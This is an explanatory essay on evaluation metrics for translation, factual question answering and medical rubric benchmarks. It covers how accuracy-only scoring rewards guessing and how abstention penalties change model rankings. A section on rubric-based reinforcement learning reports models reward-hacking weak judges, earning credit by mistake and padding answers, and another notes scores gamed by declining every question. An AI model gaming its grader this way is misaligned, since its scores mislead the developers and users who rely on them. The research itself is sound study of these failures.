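Human annotation is too slow for everyday development, so developers rely on automatic metrics. Researchers judge a metric by how often it ranks two systems in the same order as the MQM total does. In five datasets from 2023 and 2024, Shayegh and colleagues found that when one system was more accurate and the other more fluent, the MQM total ranked the more accurate one higher in 86% of cases. The part of a sum that varies more has more influence on the ranking, and the systems' average accuracy penalties had a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency. A metric can therefore do well in these tests even if it largely fails to measure fluency.

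The difference in variance has two possible causes. The annotators' judgments and the weights may make accuracy errors count for more, or the systems in the contest may differ more in accuracy than in fluency. The second cause depends on which systems happened to enter, so Shayegh and colleagues tried to remove it by creating artificial systems. For each sentence, they sorted the real translations by accuracy and gave the best to one artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on. They did the same for fluency and used both sets together.

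The new test changed the ranking of the metrics. CometKiwi XXL, which agreed with the accuracy ranking in 78% of the original conflicts, originally ordered 88.9% of system pairs correctly and finished first of 13 metrics. On the artificial systems, it ordered 80.5% correctly and finished seventh. A version of MetricX that agreed with the accuracy ranking in only 58% of the original conflicts moved from seventh (86.2%) to third (83.3%).

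The artificial test is only partly balanced, though. The MQM total still agreed with the accuracy score in 74% of conflicts between accuracy and fluency, and a metric trained only on accuracy errors ranked first. The bias also varies a lot between datasets. In 2024 the total agreed with the accuracy score in all the conflicts for Japanese to Chinese but in only 55% for English to German. Shayegh and colleagues don't claim that accuracy and fluency should count equally, and for many uses the two shouldn't. But developers who tune a system for the winning metric also adopt its bias, often without knowing that it has one. Testing each metric separately against the human scores for accuracy and fluency would reveal the bias.

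### The price of finding more errors

Detailed marks are useful only if annotators find the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RATE, a method in which annotators mark errors by category, rate their severity from 1 to 5, and then score accuracy and fluency separately out of 100. Thirteen professional translators applied it to English–Russian translations from the WMT24 contest. The contest's own annotators had used the simpler method from *Error Span Annotation*, which has no error categories and ends with one overall score. A third group, in-house evaluators with good English but not necessarily any training in translation, also used the simpler method.

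| | Contest annotators, lighter method | In-house evaluators, lighter method | Translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of contest annotators' errors covered | – | 88% | 90% |
| Share of RATE errors covered | 21% | 52% | – |

The RATE annotators covered 90% of the errors that the contest annotators marked, while the contest annotators covered only 21% of the errors that the RATE annotators marked. The 90% probably overstates the RATE annotators' coverage, because segments in which the contest annotators marked nothing count as fully covered. The contest annotators marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, so they marked nothing in at least 35% of segments. If the 90% is an average over segments, average coverage in the remaining segments was at most about 85%.

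The middle column suggests that most of the gain didn't come from RATE itself. The in-house evaluators used the lighter method and still found five times as many errors as the contest annotators. Popov and colleagues say that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method, but they could not afford to have the same people try both methods. The 2020 results suggest the same. When professional translators gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6, their ranking of the systems mostly matched the one from MQM. The ranking from the contest's original ratings, which for Chinese to English came largely from crowd workers, did not.

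The extra time allowed finer distinctions. With penalties computed in the MQM style, RATE separated all eight translations it compared, while the contest annotations of the same texts sorted them into only four groups. If the median times are a fair guide, the 3,976 annotations took more than 400 hours and would have taken fewer than 40 at the contest's pace.

RATE's separate scores also reveal differences that a total would hide. The systems are from 2024 and long outdated.

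| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human translator | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Unbabel | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| Online-G | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 | 71.4 | 69.0 |

The top three were statistically tied on the sum of error severities. Scored separately, two machine systems were more accurate than the human translator, but neither was as fluent. Accuracy and fluency scores ranked 8 of the 28 pairs (29%) in opposite orders, close to what Shayegh and colleagues found with other languages and annotators. However, Unbabel's system ranked slightly higher on fluency than on accuracy in Russian, so the explanation that its developers had sacrificed fluency for accuracy does not hold for that language.

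### How far annotators agree

Even careful experts mark different errors in the same translation. In the companion study *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had several professional linguists independently apply RATE to the same translations. The F1 between their marks was only 45.5%. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report similar disagreement with MQM in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. Agreement on segment scores was well below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The F1 for marks of the same severity was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. By category, it was 0.37 for mistranslations but only 0.18 for grammar and 0.19 for awkward style.

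A separate fluency score therefore depends on some of the least reliable error marks. The MQM total reduces their influence by giving minor errors a low weight.

Annotators can also differ more on separate criteria than on the total score. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, the harshest of six annotators gave 1.8 times the total penalty of the most lenient, but for fluency alone the ratio was 3.4. In *Beyond Prompts*, experts agreed on which of two translations was better 75% of the time by an MQM-style total, 70% by fluency and 67% by accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the total came from marked errors, while fluency and accuracy came from overall ratings.

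Averaging over many segments removes much of this noise from comparisons between systems. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. These estimates are for the total score, and a comparison on fluency alone may well require more ratings.

Revising finished annotations also helps. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to do this. Translators revising their own work added 30% more error marks for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German, while those revising a colleague's work added 59% and 55% more. Agreement between independent annotators rose after revision. Starting from a program's draft also improved the annotations and took slightly less time than starting from scratch. However, annotators can trust the draft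 too much. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors among real ones, annotators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other.

Language models may now make detailed annotation affordable. In *Beyond Prompts*, a combination of three models agreed with the experts' marks at an F1 of 52.1%, higher than the experts' agreement with one another, at about a twentieth of the cost. It also did as well as an expert at judging which of two translations was more accurate or more fluent. Almaghout and colleagues found that in most cases models agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another, but they tested older or smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave them no worked examples. Builders can probably get separate accuracy and fluency scores for new documents cheaply this way, at least for languages like Russian where someone has checked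 the models against experts.

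## Factual questions: how accuracy alone rewards guessing

The usual score for factual questions is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ranks a model that makes up answers above an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. This bias is easier to see than the bias in a translation metric.

### Why guessing never loses

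Most tests of factual knowledge give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention such as "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. A model that picks a random date for each of 3,650 strangers will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. Its accuracy will be slightly higher than if it had abstained every time, since wrong answers don't lower the score.

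Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why models still hallucinate, that is, state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Developers choose training data, designs and model versions partly by their test scores, so if the scores reward guessing, the models they keep will tend to guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

They also make a separate claim about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They show that this stage tends to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection is true. The proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Half the statements it judges are valid ones and half are random errors, and it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of possible errors.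 Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, since every person has 364 wrong dates. A model with no information about a birthday can judge it no better than chance, so its $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays of this kind that it generates are false.

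In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's rate of falsehoods is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This proof doesn't depend on how anyone scores the model, and the argument about guessing applies whatever the reason for the model's ignorance. Scores matter in later stages of training, which could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. A better score can remove the reward for inventing a birthday the model doesn't know, although it can't supply the correct date.

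Kalai and colleagues offer less proof for their claim about incentives than for their claim about pretraining. They show mathematically which behaviour maximises the score, but they do not measure how strongly developers respond to the score.

### How existing tests grade "I don't know"

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks, or standard tests, from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine marked each item right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included two multiple-choice tests with no "I don't know" option and SWE-bench, in which a model's repair to a program passes or fails the program's tests.

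The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. An unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer that is partly invented.

These results matter more for some of the tests than for others. One of the nine tests checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing without commas, where abstaining hardly applies. In another case, a programmer can run a proposed repair and see whether it fails. The problem is most serious when someone asks for a date or a dosage, because they often have no such way to check the answer.

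One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, already reports a second criterion, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. But a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work.

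### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI uses it to compare two of its own models, both now outdated. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three, per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
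| Score if each error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it answers three quarters of the questions incorrectly. It leads only if errors carry almost no penalty. If a correct answer earns one point and each error loses $L$ points, the two models tie when $22 - 26L = 24 - 75L$, which gives $L \approx 0.04$. Any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

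Accuracy is a form of recall, and it doesn't measure precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct. Precision is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

The comparison is also evidence against a strong version of the incentive claim. OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so the company evidently cared about more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

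### What a wrong answer should cost

The penalty can be set so that guessing pays only above a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

points from answering. This is positive when $p > L/(1 + L)$. Call this threshold $t$ and solve for $L$:

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

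For a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure averages $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it averages $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain, and at exactly 75% the choice makes no difference. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

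Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, the same scores as under the penalty.

Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers. But such a penalty leads a model to abstain when it should only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

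### Telling the model the penalty

Students who lose marks for wrong answers are usually told so before they start, but language models usually aren't. A test with a hidden penalty therefore partly measures whether a model's tendency to guess happens to suit that penalty, and no model can do best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which each question states the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The same model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high.

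Stating the scoring rule in the instructions can by itself change a ranking. In a new run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. When the instructions said that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% while o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, could answer slightly more questions correctly, but ordinary accuracy had hidden this by mixing knowledge with willingness to guess.

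Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. Each cell below gives the average score on SimpleQA without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Errors cost 1, not stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Errors cost 1, stated |
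|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looks only at that number would reject it. When the rubric is stated, the safeguard improves every model's results in both columns.

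The third column is less impressive than it looks, though, because it uses a different safeguard. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model always gives the better of its two answers. The second column shows that a hidden penalty of 1 already favours the safeguard for all four models, so most of the change in incentive comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also helps, since without the safeguard every model scores higher when it knows about the penalty of 1 than when the penalty is hidden, and Grok 4 rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

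The models were still overconfident. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

Ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use in this respect. Tests with a stated rubric don't measure whether a model answers medical questions more carefully than football questions without being told to. This limitation matters less to a builder, who writes the application's instructions and can include the penalty in them.

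### A second score has to count

OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests to the existing accuracy tests has little effect while the main scoreboards still reward guessing. A developer who makes a model more cautious gains on one or two specialised tests but loses on many well-known ones.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows what happens when the second score counts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but don't say by how much, so the rubric is only half open. With $c$ right answers and $i$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions, the benchmark reports

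$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N - c}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{N}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers. The net score subtracts 1 point for each error, so it suits uses where the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

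In autumn 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version with 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
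| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, which means that its accuracy must have been below 50%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, in which this benchmark is worth 15 points out of 100. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes up to 10 of these points and the absence of hallucination up to 5. Carbon therefore scores about 10.3 points and Fable about 8.4. If all 15 points went to accuracy, Fable would score 10.2 and Carbon 8.8. Including hallucination in the score gives developers competing for a place in this ranking a reason to reduce it, which a separate table of hallucination rates would not.

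It is harder to say whether developers have responded to the scoring. The best net score was 4.8 in November 2025, before the index included the benchmark. A year later it was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions. But models also learned many more facts in that year, and nobody has separated the effect of the scoring from the effect of better models.

### When declining becomes the easy way to score

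A criterion that penalizes wrong answers can also be gamed, because a program that declines every question never makes an error. At one point, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed for the original AA-Omniscience was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right. A builder who chose it for its hallucination rate would probably get a program that rarely answers.

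The net score limits this strategy but does not eliminate it. A program that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues calculate that it would have come fourth among the 36 models in their first comparison. They treat this as a weakness of the metric and suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for an error. But the result seems fair if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. All but three of the models were wrong at least as often as they were right, so a user in that situation would have been no worse off without those models.

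The weights in the overall ranking were a more serious problem. In early 2026, accuracy and the absence of hallucination were worth 6.25 points each, according to VentureBeat. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it scored about 4.1 of the 12.5 points. A program that declined every question would have scored 6.25. Under the present weights, that program would score 5 points and Gemini 3 Pro would score 6.

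The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives one more correct answer, because its denominator includes only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 54 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 6. Its hallucination rate is 40/46, or 87%. If it then answers one of the 6 correctly, the rate rises to 40/45, or 89%. The model's total still rises slightly because accuracy counts double, but with equal weights it would have fallen.

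The hallucination rate also doesn't show how far to trust an answer. In the first comparison, the rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. Their accuracies were 16% and 39%, so per 100 questions Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable. Precision measures this reliability directly, and anyone can calculate it from the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

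### Choosing a penalty for a use

The right penalty for an error depends on its consequences. Kalai and colleagues give the example that a model usually does less harm by inventing the meaning of an acronym than by inventing the weight limit of a lift. They don't expect test designers to agree on a penalty for every use, which is partly why they prefer to state a range of penalties and score models on each.

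A builder can try several penalties using published counts of right and wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, Fable scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.54 points. At the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, the two are practically tied, with Fable at 57 and Carbon at 56. At 3 points, Fable scores 2 and Carbon 45. These calculations assume that telling the models the penalty would not change their behavior, but the SimpleQA experiment suggests that it would. A builder who wants a high penalty should therefore state it in the instructions and run the test again.

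Which model scores best also depends on the subject. In the first comparison, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall and in law, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health. Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 questions they originally published are too few for reliable results on a single field, so choosing a model by subject requires the full set.

Declining can also have a cost, which all these scores set at zero. If a company pays someone to look up each question that its program declines, and this costs $a$ on the same scale, the program should answer when $p - (1 - p)L > -a$, or

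$$p > \frac{L - a}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of 3 and a cost of 0.5 for each abstention, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%.

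## Medical rubrics: what a long checklist fails to check

A judge needs only the right name or date to grade an answer on SimpleQA. A question about a baby's fever has no single right answer, and a good reply has to do several things. Test designers therefore grade such replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The best-known medical example, HealthBench, has tens of thousands of criteria.

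### How HealthBench awards points

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a UK government version of the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test.

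Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe faults. A judge model, normally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. If criterion $j$ is worth $w_j$ points, and $z_j$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reply scores

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

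In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from their company's medical assistant. A user asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
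| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no | 0 |

The reply earns −3 of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. A reply that only told the user to call for help at once would score 0.40. One that covered fluids and dosage first and mentioned the emergency call only at the end would score 0.60.

The official calculation keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise each negative score to zero before averaging, so a dangerous reply with a negative score counts the same as a useless reply that scores zero. Two replies scoring −0.12 and 0.60 then average 0.30 instead of 0.24.

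HealthBench also breaks down its scores in two ways. One groups the criteria by the quality they test: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). The other groups the conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and recognising when important information is missing. The developer of a symptom checker can therefore look up the score for emergency referrals without relying on the total.

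The main attraction of a rubric is that users can trace every point to a sentence anyone can read. A builder who sees that a model lost 10 points for not mentioning emergency help can decide whether that matters for the application. The CoNLL score and neural translation metrics don't let builders trace points this way.

### How well judges and physicians agree

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. HealthBench includes 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for use across many conversations, and 186 physicians checked replies against them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement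 more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

As a judge, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 in a rerun. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians.

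Two judges with similar agreement can still give different scores. Gemma scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the 34 shared criteria, but was more lenient on criteria written for individual conversations. No single correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's, so a builder should compare only models graded by the same judge.

### From a test to a training signal

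In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to open-ended questions by grading answers against rubrics. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns, as in the DistressBench score. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about pitfalls have a weight of 0.9 and are worded so that avoiding the fault earns the credit. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one earns 1.3/2.0 =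 0.65.

Gunjal and colleagues trained models with several different rewards and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. A model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge graded answers against a reference answer and 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, no better than generated ones.

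However, the 35.9% came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10. Nobody can trace that grade to particular criteria, so the variant loses much of the rubric's main advantage. Gunjal and colleagues found that the weighted sum gave more control but could be brittle. HealthBench is also a checklist, so a higher score on it partly shows that training on one checklist helps a model satisfy another.

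### When the judge gives credit by mistake

A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from such mistakes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

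Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

According to the panel's majority vote, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. The share of wrong credits is much higher among new credits because training favours answers that earn points, whether or not they deserve them.

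The rising share doesn't prove that the number of mistakes grew. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and the deserved ones then fall from 61 to 21 while the wrong ones stay at 39, the share also rises to 65%. But on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Nothing in the weak judge's own scores indicated that training should stop. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score at step 450 was 0.316. Versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters showed the same rise in the share of wrong credits under the weak judge.

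Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The three main causes are about equally common. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and having a kidney test | Advises only stopping ibuprofen |
| Crediting something left unsaid | 34.6% | Explains that a paracetamol overdose can damage the liver before symptoms appear | Tells the user to go to hospital even if they feel well, but not why |
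| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | Recommends adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | Recommends an antihistamine |

The harm varies, since the user in the second example still goes to hospital, while the one in the third may not get a treatment that could save their life. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria would probably prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

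The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts on a separate set of answers. The strong judge had a macro-F1 of 80.2, the panel members had between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge had 76.3. Because the strong judge and the panel members scored so closely, it is unclear which is right when the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave. HealthBench supports the case against the weak judge, so that case is stronger.

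Training also helped less than telling the model the criteria. By the panel's grading, the untrained model earned 0.25 of the available medical reward normally and 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions. Training with the weak judge reached 0.38 at best. Many criteria state the required fact, so the instructions contained some of the answers. But a builder with a short list of requirements for every reply can put it in the instructions, just as they can state the penalty for a wrong answer.

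### What no criterion asks

Even a perfect judge would overlook a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The expected answer is between 1 and 4 years. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria require a short, focused answer, but none checks whether everything else in the answer is true.

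This imbalance is typical. In a sample of 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% was for checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

They then compared the original model with the one trained on medicine with the strong judge. Graders who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same three panel models preferred the original on 78.4% when they graded without it. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

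| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model improved most on the criteria that were easiest to satisfy by adding text. It met 60.4% of the criteria requiring a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%, but only 33.7% of those requiring a specific fact, up from 21.1%.

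*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric of this kind as measuring recall without precision. The data fit that description. As answers covered more of the required content, they also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The model was adding text of about the same reliability, and the rubric counted the required content in that text but not the false claims.

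The effect was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Among prompts where both sets of graders had a clear favourite, the graders without the rubric chose the original on 57%. Criteria that penalise faults carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, which may explain part of the difference. But the trained model's answers to these prompts were also shorter, at 3,444 characters.

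HealthBench still rewards longer answers. OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, introduced a correction that deducts points for each character beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies this correction to the hardest 1,000 HealthBench conversations. KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers average about 4,100 characters, scores 25.3 after the correction, while GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers average about 1,700, scores 41.2. Undoing the correction gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol, so the correction reverses their order.

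Physicians working without AI scored only 0.13 on HealthBench when OpenAI tested them. This may be partly because a busy doctor's short reply leaves out much of what the physicians who wrote the criteria would ideally include.

### Whether graders without a rubric are a better standard

The graders without a rubric still had instructions that listed five qualities, the ones in the table above other than the overall rating. Padding counts directly against an answer on two of these, conciseness and relevance. The graders also had to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. They were therefore using a second, much shorter rubric, and some of the reversal reflects the difference between the two lists.

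The scale for factual correctness also counts errors rather than measuring the share of claims that are wrong. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and should get about 5 out of 7, while an answer with 40 claims has four errors and should get about 3. Counting errors is defensible in medicine, since a single false claim can harm a patient even among many true ones. But the lower rating doesn't mean that the trained model knew less.

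Better evidence comes from an independent experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model on medical rubrics and tested it with HealthBench's shared physician criteria, which were not used in training. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby's fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. A language model graded the answers, but physicians had chosen the criteria. The paper attributes much of the problem to how the criteria are combined, and gives less weight to missing criteria than Mahmoud and colleagues do.

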